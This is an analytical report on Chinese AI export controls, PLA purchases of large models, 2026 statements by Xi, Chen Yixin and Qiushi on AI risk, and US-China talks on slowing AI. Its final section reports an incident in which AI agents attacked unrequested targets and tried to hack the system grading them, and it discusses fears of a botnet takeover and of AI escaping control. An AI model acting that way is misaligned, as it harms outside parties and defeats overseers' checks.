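Chinese officials began to guard AI expertise soon after DeepSeek's success. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive as leverage in negotiations.

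In 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed harsher penalties for stealing AI technology. The power of American models such as Mythos had increased their concern. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, saw a parallel with recent moves in Washington. But Xi had endorsed both open source and security in a speech that July, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two.

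On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and science published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that restricted items could include models with at least two trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. A commerce ministry spokesman told Xinhua that the treatment depends on how the technology leaves China.

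| What a company does with a controlled technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access to a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Publishes AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Export controls apply |
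| Exports the core technology of a model trained on sensitive national data | Banned |
| Exports tools that generate and mutate malicious code | Banned |

While the ministries consider the final text, companies must register any such transfer beforehand and report its recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. The duty also applies when a foreign buyer takes control of a company that owns one of the technologies, so the state can learn of the takeover in time to object.

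The spokesman justified the controls partly as a way to keep AI under human control, and a ban on exporting malicious-code tools serves safety. The draft also sets a size threshold, which the CAC's filing rules lack, but the threshold applies only to exported models.

So far registration has not stopped large releases. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 4 November Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, an American website where anyone in the world can download them. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the proposed threshold.

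## How the Chinese military buys and uses large AI models, 2023 to 2026

Like anyone else, the PLA can download a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro without a contract with the developer. Once the weights are on an isolated military network, outsiders cannot see how officers use them. Public evidence of military use therefore comes mostly from what the PLA has to buy or chooses to publish, such as servers, custom software, patents and research papers.

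### What the PLA bought in 2023 and 2024

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) collects 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. It is CSET's follow-up to its count of purchases in 2020. The 2,090 notices that include a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract, close to the 2020 average. That total is about 3 percent of what DeepSeek raised in October 2026, so public contracts of this kind could not pay for a frontier model.

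Purchases were rising. The PLA published 1,039 such notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 percent (the figure in the study is 16 percent). Their value rose by 12.5 percent. Comparing these figures with the 343 contracts CSET found in 2020 would be misleading, because the newer study used a language model to help sort the notices and applied a broader definition that includes virtual reality and factory robots.

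McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 organisations that won two or more contracts, out of 1,560 that won at least one. Of the 338, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. They won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did, but the state-owned companies' contracts were worth more on average, at about $747,000 against $170,000. The categories depend on what companies say about themselves, and many of the vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

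iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary of iFlytek, was the most successful nontraditional vendor. Its 20 contracts included ones for a speech translation system and decision-support software. Harbin Engineering University won a contract for software that reassigns tasks within a swarm of underwater vehicles. Other buyers wanted drone simulators and programs that combine data from different sensors.

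Like the 2020 count, the study excludes classified purchases. Private companies probably have a smaller share of all military AI work than of the public contracts, because the PLA has more reason to advertise publicly when it wants bids from companies it does not already know.

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), reviewed more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a deepfake system that could draw on material in at least ten languages. A third wanted a large language model to search the internet for information about people the PLA might try to influence. Many requests concerned finding ships and submarines, where the United States has an advantage.

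None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests the PLA was paying for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects produced anything soldiers now use.

### Large models in tenders, patents and papers

The PLA was interested in commercial language models before DeepSeek became famous. In October 2024 a military buyer asked for Zhipu's GLM models to run on an office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises a report by two US House committees.

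DeepSeek became the PLA's favourite in 2025. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. That is a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's purchasing platform carries every day. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts.

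The Chinese military seeks large AI models for jobs ranging from clerical work to attack. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising hacking and defence, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS describes a notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases, so it may concern the same project.

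Researchers affiliated with the military make bolder claims. A team at Xi'an Technological University wrote that its DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this, and the speed does not show that the assessments were good. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, warns that organisations developing or selling such tools for intelligence work have an incentive to exaggerate how well the tools perform.

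Some military researchers have trained their own models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, many of which involve distillation. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model for use inside military networks. A team at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for monitoring social media.

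Both American models were small or old when the review appeared. Other papers in the review describe shrinking an image model so that a drone can analyse video after losing contact with its operator.

The table separates what researchers have tried, what the PLA has asked to buy, and what someone has shown or said is in use.

| Stage | Documented examples | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | The Xi'an planning system; a Beihang University patent for using DeepSeek in drone swarms; target recognition in simulated naval operations | Whether the results hold outside the laboratory |
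| Purchase requests | GLM on an office network; the DeepSeek cyber range; servers for a command system able to run Qwen and DeepSeek, sought in January 2026 | Whether suppliers delivered and units kept the product |
| Shown or reportedly in use | The P60, a DeepSeek-powered support vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025; aircraft designers using DeepSeek for research | Whether any PLA unit operates the vehicle |

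None of these examples shows a PLA unit using a large model in a real operation. The House committees did not identify such a case either, according to IANS. This is weak evidence that the PLA has not used one in an operation, because it would keep such use secret.

The Pentagon's latest report on the PLA, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says that China continues to speed up its development of military AI. It also concludes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, a deadline that leaves little time for slow testing. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes the report's finding that Chinese developers of language models narrowed the gap with American developers in 2024.

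CNAS (2026) argues that the Party treats advanced AI from at least seven Chinese developers as essential to military modernization. The PLA's tenders show demand for these companies' models, but a model a year or two old could do most of the jobs described in public, so the tenders don't show that the PLA needs the newest ones.

Hacking is probably the main exception, because a stronger model may find and exploit flaws that a weaker one misses. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China cite an American developer's finding from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also report that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's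 headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees have only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the two, and do not say what the visitors discussed.

### What slows adoption

Secrecy makes commercial models harder for the PLA to use. An officer cannot put classified reports into a public chatbot, so the unit needs its own servers and people who can adapt the model to military material. In May 2026 a buyer wanted DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to run on an internal network without internet access. The PLA is also still short of combat data and foreign radar signatures, which a model trained on public text cannot supply.

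It is less clear how much American chip controls hold the PLA back. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which the United States bans from export to China, to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Reuters found that researchers at military-linked universities mentioned Nvidia's A100 in 35 patent applications from the past two years and Huawei's Ascend chips in 15. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology (NUDT), told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". Nvidia says China has more than enough domestic chips for its military applications. Both statements could be true, since sixteen processors can run a useful model but are far too few to train a frontier one.

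Testing is another obstacle. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese defence institutes evaluating DeepSeek found that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. Commanders can work around slow responses in office work, but not during a missile attack. The samples were also too small to support firm conclusions.

Many purchasing requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which favours established companies and keeps out some start-ups with newer ideas.

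Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. This gives it a reason to adopt AI quickly. But officers who make poor plans are also likely to be bad at noticing flaws in plans the systems produce.

The purges may slow decisions further. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) lists widespread removals of generals and admirals, including some not previously public, among the Pentagon report's main revelations. The Party also decided in July 2024 to step up investigations of collusion between the public and private sectors. An officer who has seen colleagues removed has good reason to avoid signing an unusual contract with a small private company. But the purges may also have removed people who would have objected to a system that Xi wanted. No public source measures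 either effect.

### What PLA writers warn about

Supporters of DeepSeek inside the military emphasise its cost and independence from foreign suppliers. NUDT researchers claim that it uses about 40 percent less energy in training than systems like GPT-4, with the same accuracy. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training energy, so that comparison must depend on estimates. Experts at NUDT and the Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute back the use of DeepSeek, but their institutions still want military testing to confirm its claimed benefits and want people to keep authority over it.

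Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy are more critical. They consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and think V3 fits better, but say V3 reasons less deeply and sometimes gives dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The size comparison is odd because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the full versions have the same number of parameters. The experts may have had smaller versions in mind.

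Some analysts fear that enemies could manipulate a model that contains open-source parts, or that it could leak data. They also worry that officers will act on automated reasoning they cannot inspect, which would weaken human oversight and make it harder to say who is responsible for a death. Supporters of wide deployment propose checks on the model, watermarks to trace it and stronger log-in controls. Those measures address theft and tampering, but would do little to stop a model from recommending the wrong target.

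The recent Chinese papers discuss escalation less than reliability, although PLA officers had warned of the danger of escalation before 2021. Probasco and colleagues describe how AI could cause it. The PLA has asked for systems that read news, social media and government sources to predict political events. If such a system misread an American exercise as preparation for an attack, and officers trusted it, China could respond to a threat that did not exist. A deliberate American signal of restraint could also fail if the software ignored it.

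None of the PLA writers whom Cheung and Lau cite asks for slower development of general-purpose models. They want models that run on small devices, give consistent answers and leave decisions to commanders. Some of their complaints would justify faster development, because officers who find compact models too shallow will want better ones. Their concerns could delay a particular weapon until it passes its tests, while civilian laboratories continue to train larger models.

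### Autonomous weapons and the military AI summits

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but not on developing them. Its position paper that year for the United Nations talks in Geneva gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- They act without human control throughout the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
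- They kill regardless of conditions or targets.
- They learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics. A drone that chooses its own targets but obeys an order to return would fall outside this definition. China could therefore support the ban and still build most of the autonomous weapons that worry other governments. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, with similar characteristics, and "acceptable" ones that people can control and suspend. In 2023 it abstained when a UN General Assembly committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons.

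Purchases fit this narrow position. Reuters saw two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. The Taipei Times notes that Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep weapons under human control, but they have not said how much control is enough.

China has become less willing to sign the statements of the international summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, it endorsed a general call to action, as did the United States and dozens of other countries. In Seoul in September 2024, it sent a delegation but did not endorse a more detailed "blueprint" that about 60 countries supported. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the final declaration. None of these texts is binding, so signing would have constrained China little.

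The Seoul blueprint included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Xi accepted that principle in a meeting with President Biden two months later, so it was probably not what he objected to in September. He may have disliked other parts of the text, or preferred a direct agreement with Washington to a document shaped by American allies.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly.

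The commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention the software that warns of an incoming attack or recommends targets, although a false warning could lead a human leader to launch by mistake. The two sides did not define human control or arrange any inspections.

Xi also gave up little, because a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself would weaken his authority over them, which he has spent years strengthening. But the statement committed him personally to a limit on military AI, and officers who want people to keep control can now cite it.

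It did not open a channel between the two armed forces. In the same month, the PLA rejected a meeting with the US defence secretary, and in late 2024 it ignored a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Department of Defense concludes that China treats such contacts as a way to reward or punish Washington. The two governments reached a further understanding on military decisions in November 2026, which a later section covers.

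### Does anyone in the PLA want to slow AI down?

Some people in the PLA publicly call for careful use of AI. Researchers at its academies publish criticisms of DeepSeek, and the *PLA Daily* repeatedly says that commanders must have the final say. Public sources show no comparable group calling for slower frontier development. Such people may exist, but an officer with this view would be contradicting Xi's goal of winning superiority in AI.

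Even so, the PLA might not strongly oppose a coordinated slowdown. Most of its documented projects use existing models, which it could keep adapting during a freeze on new training. McFaul and Bresnick point out that commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's most capable models, so slowing those laboratories would eventually slow the PLA too. But the American armed forces would face the same limit, and Chinese officers who believe the PLA is behind might welcome that.

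Verification would be much harder for the PLA to accept. Inspectors looking for secret training runs might want access to military computing centres, and the PLA has refused even telephone calls with its American counterparts. Its cyber units would also have more to lose than units that use AI for translation or maintenance. The PLA would therefore be more likely to tolerate a limit on civilian laboratories, if it also applied to the United States, than a limit that covered the PLA's own networks.

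## What Xi, the security minister and the Party journal said about AI risk in 2026

The PLA researchers who criticise DeepSeek do not make national policy, but between July and November 2026 people closer to the centre of power also described what they feared from AI. Xi gave a speech in Shanghai, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) updated its safety framework, and the minister of state security published an essay. *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, then ran an article that mentioned a threat to human survival. Xi's speech carries the most authority. The essay and the article rank about two steps lower, and the framework is technical guidance.

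### Xi's speech of 17 July

Xi said at the opening of the World AI Conference that countries should develop AI openly, keep it safe and controllable, respect the variety of civilisations, and improve global governance.

Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on the second point, quotes Xi as saying that AI should be a "trusted tool" and must always remain under human control. Xinhua's reporters link his remarks on safety to speed, writing that the faster AI advances, the more carefully governments must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the sooner they must improve measures against *shikong* (失控), or loss of control. "Loss of control" is more specific than the "unprecedented risks and challenges" in the official account of his Politburo speech in April 2025. But *shikong* can describe almost anything that gets out of hand, including a riot or an epidemic, and the quoted passages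 don't explain what Xi thought might get out of hand.

Xi compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's reporters added in their own words that making AI trustworthy did not mean shackling its development, which shows how the state news agency wanted people to understand Xi.

To address AI's risks, Xi again called for the system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response that he had proposed in 2025. He also urged countries to oppose the overuse of "national security" in AI and any attempt to put one country's security above another's. He named no government, but American export controls are the obvious target.

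Xi told the conference that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. China had just helped found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Xinhua calls the first intergovernmental body for AI. It aims to help developing countries build up AI faster. That aim is compatible with a limit on frontier training, because those countries mostly need cheap, reliable models, but the organisation would be an odd place to negotiate such a limit.

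### The framework of September

The CAC released its updated governance framework around 1 September. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that it recognises both loss of control and the biological risks of AI. Version 2.0 had covered both a year earlier, so including them again mainly shows that Chinese regulators have not dropped the subject. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) describes the release as quiet and contrasts it with Beijing's rejection that month of American proposals on the pace of AI development.

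CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Officials who hold this view can take loss of control seriously and will want better tests and monitoring, but they will see less need to delay the technology.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his essay on 13 September in the CAC's magazine. He began with AI's value to the state. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates a passage in which Chen calls AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers. Chen wanted the state to treat AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as the main driver and security as the "baseline requirement". He then listed six risks, which the Chinese financial site JRJ summarised the next day.

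1. AI threatens political security. More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. "Hostile forces" can use fake recordings and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and stir up conflict. Lee adds that Chen feared a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest.
2. AI makes cyber-attacks easier. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which software finds flaws on an industrial scale and AI fights AI. He saw a serious danger to the networks that run China's critical infrastructure.
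3. AI helps spies and causes leaks. Foreign agencies use it to collect and analyse Chinese data, while Chinese users type sensitive material into foreign products. Chen also criticised open-source agent tools, including one nicknamed "lobster" that became a craze in early 2026, because outsiders could take over a user's device through them.
4. AI development is becoming more unequal. Certain countries use blacklists, export controls, technical standards and closed software to keep others behind, and justify this as national security.
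5. AI disrupts social governance. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen prejudice, and it is hard to assign responsibility for automated decisions. AI has also developed so quickly that laws and ethical rules often lag behind it.
6. AI changes war. Whoever has the algorithms that sense, judge and strike most precisely will hold the initiative. Chen's example was the conflict involving the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he thought AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one.

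None of the six risks on Chen's list is an AI system escaping human control. The closest is the remote takeover of an agent, in which another person gains control. People or governments, many of them foreign, cause most of the harm on the list. Chen treats speed as a problem only under the fifth risk, where his concern is that the rules come too late.

Chen's passage on war is also narrower than some of what PLA researchers have written. He mentions AI that merges intelligence, recognises targets, supports decisions and shapes opinion. In the summary, these appear as advantages one side can gain over another. Several military writers had worried that automated systems might misread an enemy or leave commanders too little time to think, but the summary does not include that concern.

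The American models in the second risk could give Chen, as security minister, a reason to want a slowdown. If Chinese networks are most exposed to models that only American companies have, a freeze would at least stop the danger from growing. But it would also preserve the American lead in cyber skills, which gives him an equally good reason to prefer catching up.

### What Chen wants done

Chen's proposals suggest that he wanted China to catch up. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he called for more research into the basic principles of AI and into chips and software. He also asked for closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and issue early warnings. Lee also lists stronger Party leadership and tighter control of data and online information. Caixin noted that Chen presented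 all this as carrying out the current five-year plan's national security reforms.

Two of these proposals could matter for frontier AI. Chen called for faster work on laws that cover AI research and development as well as its use. China's filing rules exempt research that a company keeps from the public, so such a law could give regulators power over a model before it is finished. But China Daily did not report what the law would require, and it might only protect secrets and training data.

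It is also unclear whether the supervision platform would monitor large models for dangerous capabilities or track rumours and foreign hacking, though the second seems more likely given the six risks. No agency is named to run it, but the Ministry of State Security (MSS) probably hopes for a role, since its head proposes a national warning system. The MSS currently has little to do with licensing models, so the platform could give it more influence over AI companies.

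Chen ended with foreign policy, opposing "hegemonism and technological barriers" and calling for countries to exchange technology and share its benefits. American proposals for a slowdown often involve continued limits on Chinese access to chips. Chen would count those limits under his fourth risk, so a proposal would have to look different from an export control to win the MSS's support.

### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

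Two months later, *Qiushi* went further than Chen. Its 16 November issue published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), or "How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance". *Qiushi* gives no office or institution for Qing Yuan (青原), which may be a pen name, so the article's authority comes from the journal.

Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), the author adds, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there might even be major risks to human survival. Qing Yuan states the first claim as fact and the others as possibilities, and gives no examples of either. The warning comes near the end of a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, after discussion of forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military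 algorithms whose mistakes could quickly escalate a conflict.

Readers disagree about the translation. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst". *Baofa* is the ordinary word for the eruption of a volcano or the outbreak of a war. On this reading, Qing Yuan could simply be describing the present rush of new models and products, rather than rapid self-improvement by AI, which is the phrase's technical meaning.

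The technical meaning fits the rest of the article better. Qing Yuan describes AI as able to iterate on its own and writes that advanced agents already show signs of continual self-evolution, which makes the limits of their abilities hard to predict with conventional tests. The choice of translation changes how the danger might arise in Qing Yuan's account, but in both readings the article still refers to unexpected goals and human survival.

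At a forum in Beijing on 4 July, Zeng Yi, who heads the city's AI safety institute, warned that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, according to the news site Guancha. Zeng is a scientist who has given such warnings for years, so it is more significant that a Party journal printed a similar warning as its own analysis.

In June, *Qiushi*'s website had published an article from the journal *Red Flag Manuscript* that took a different view. Its author, Yang Jianlei, called panic about machines replacing humans a kind of "fog" that could lead to strategic misjudgement, and described AI as a tool without consciousness or values of its own. The two articles show that Party publications carry both views. They do not prove that the Party changed its mind, because Yang was one of three outside experts whom the editors had invited and he may have been thinking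 partly of jobs.

On 27 November the website ran three short follow-ups that reuse passages of the article almost unchanged. The one on dangers repeats word for word the sentence about an intelligence explosion. Xi had met President Trump eight days earlier, and the editors evidently saw no need to soften the sentence afterwards. But the follow-ups add no new argument, so they are little evidence that the idea was gaining support.

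### What *Qiushi* recommends

Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to develop and share tools for detecting deepfakes, tracing software flaws and identifying risks, and to use AI itself in testing and emergency response. The aim is for innovation and risk control to advance together, so that technology no longer runs ahead of governance. Qing Yuan does not suggest slowing the technology, though that would also serve this aim.

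The article also repeats Xi's words on keeping AI under human control and calls for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but it doesn't define them. A ban on systems that improve themselves without human direction would seriously limit frontier developers, while a ban on using AI for terrorism would barely affect them. Qing Yuan also wants each country to choose its own form of regulation and to leave industry reasonable room to experiment.

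The third follow-up repeats that governments should begin with easy subjects, such as climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and services for ordinary people, because a broad agreement is unlikely soon. Success there would build trust for harder talks. This is sensible if there are many years to build trust, but it fits badly with the claim that frontier models are already slipping out of control.

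In the follow-up on gaps in governance, as in the original, the author blames the delay on "certain countries" that keep issuing export controls and form small clubs outside the United Nations. The author says this has reduced trust between the major powers and that cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment has stalled. China and the United States would probably need something like joint risk assessment before they could agree on which systems to limit.

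### How the four texts compare

| Text | Main danger | Who or what causes it | Remedy | Does it propose slower development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech | Misuse and loss of control | Mostly unspecified | Laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response | No, AI should run both fast and steadily |
| CAC framework | Includes loss of control and biological risks | AI systems and people who misuse them | Safety guidance | No such proposal reported |
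| Chen's essay | Threats to the Party, its networks and its secrets | Hostile forces, foreign spies and rival governments | Security reviews, a supervision platform, new laws and domestic technology | No |
| *Qiushi* article | Harm across borders, up to a threat to human survival | Criminals, armed forces, rival governments and AI itself | Safety technology, red lines and cooperation on easy subjects first | No |

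Xi, Chen and Qing Yuan all accept that AI is moving faster than the rules for it, and all want faster rulemaking. Chinese officials are therefore willing to call AI's pace a problem, which gives foreign negotiators a basis for discussion, but so far they have expected regulators rather than developers to address it.

The *Qiushi* article is also the only one of these statements that clearly treats an AI system as something that might pursue its own goals. Xi's words could be read that way, but they don't have to be. Chen, who has the most direct responsibility for state security, lists six risks, and none of them is close to this idea.

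### Control and speed, or safety and speed?

Lee, who works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, suggests a way to understand this pattern in her essay of 29 September. In her view, Americans argue about safety and speed, meaning how quickly companies should build more powerful models when nobody can yet test them properly, while the main Chinese argument is about control and speed. Chinese officials ask whether the spread of AI will weaken the Party's command of information, data and social order, and by speed they often mean how fast AI is adopted.

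Lee identifies the side favouring control with the MSS and the CAC, and the side favouring speed with the economic planners, the industry ministry and local officials who want new computing centres. Lee admits that the fit is imperfect. The industry ministry also helped write the rules on labelling AI content, and all of these bodies answer to the Party leadership.

If Chen fears enemies who use AI against the Party, that fear is consistent with Beijing's refusal to slow AI development, because China can answer the threat with censorship, better defences and stronger models of its own. The combination puzzled foreign readers in September, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) treated the two as conflicting. Lee concludes that Chen sees security as the political condition that lets development continue.

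Some Chinese researchers do worry about frontier models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, based on an idea it calls the AI-45° Law. On a graph of capability against safety, a 45-degree line means that both rise at the same rate. Taken literally, the law would require a laboratory to wait if its safety work fell behind. But Lee finds that the researchers who think this way have far less power than the security and industrial ministries. Companies worry more about a political violation that could put them out of business than about a distant catastrophe.

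Chen's essay is Lee's clearest evidence, but Chen is in charge of catching spies and would naturally write about them, so his list reveals more about the MSS than about what Xi or the science ministry fears. The *Qiushi* article appeared seven weeks after Lee wrote, and its warning about AI's own goals is hard to explain as concern about the Party's control over information.

Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, gives that warning more weight. According to jacquesthibs, he calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Sheehan had already argued in 2024 that Chinese views were changing, and the article fits that trend. His judgement is about the language and does not depend on a change in policy. The article does not call for a slowdown, and jacquesthibs notes that others may read it as the journal's own opinion.

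Both can be right. The *Qiushi* article shows that fear of losing control of AI can now be expressed in an important Party journal. Lee's account still describes the remedies better, because even Qing Yuan proposes monitoring, domestic choice and room for industry. If Xi or a Central Committee decision repeated the words about human survival, that would be much stronger evidence of a change than three follow-ups on a website.

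Public reaction in China is hard to interpret. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that warnings of doom seem remote and Western to many people there. If an AI system went wrong, the state could cut the power, shut down the internet and arrest those responsible. That might work for a chatbot in a Chinese data centre, but not for a model that people in other countries have already downloaded. Qing Yuan argues that no state can deal with such risks alone.

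In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) attributes the quiet in that debate to "control, not consent". Chinese state media can still publish a case for caution about superintelligence, though this falls well short of endorsing it. Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*, subtitled "Better slow than sorry", reprints excerpts from a *China Daily* interview about machines that surpass people in every respect and may be harder to control. The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own.

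Chinese AI developers seem less troubled by self-improvement than Qing Yuan is. According to jacquesthibs, Tencent's chief AI scientist calls it "a very plain idea", and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in artificial general intelligence but not yet in superintelligence. That might explain why a laboratory could read the warning in *Qiushi* and carry on as before.

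## How Beijing answered American calls to slow AI in 2026

Beijing and Washington negotiated about AI in the same months that Xi, Chen Yixin and *Qiushi* described its dangers. Xi and President Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for serious incidents. The best-known call for a slowdown came from the head of an American AI company, and Trump played it down before the Chinese government had replied.

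### From the May summit to September

After the May summit, American officials still had to work out whom to talk to in China about AI, the question Sheehan's guide tried to answer. Over the summer the two governments argued about distillation. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters. In early September American security agencies publicly accused Chinese developers of using it to copy American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. So when the proposal for a slowdown arrived a few days later, Beijing was already treating American security arguments about AI as commercial ones.

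### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

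He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps, which did not need to happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
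2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The third step of Amodei's plan involves China. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres in other countries.

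Washington was not to trade these restrictions for Chinese restraint. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) summarised the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The essay also called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first.

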